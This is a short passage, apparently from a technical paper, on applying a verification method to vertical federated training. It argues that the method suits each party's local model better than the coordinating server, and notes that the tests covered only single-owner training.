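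For vertical training, the method suits the local models better than the coordinating server. The insurer may read its own columns, so it can process them on its own unprotected GPU without any loss of privacy, and its partners could use the checks to confirm that it followed the agreed procedure. An unprotected GPU on the server would expose every party's embeddings to the server's operator. The tests covered only training by a single owner, so the overhead of coordinating the checks among several companies is unknown.
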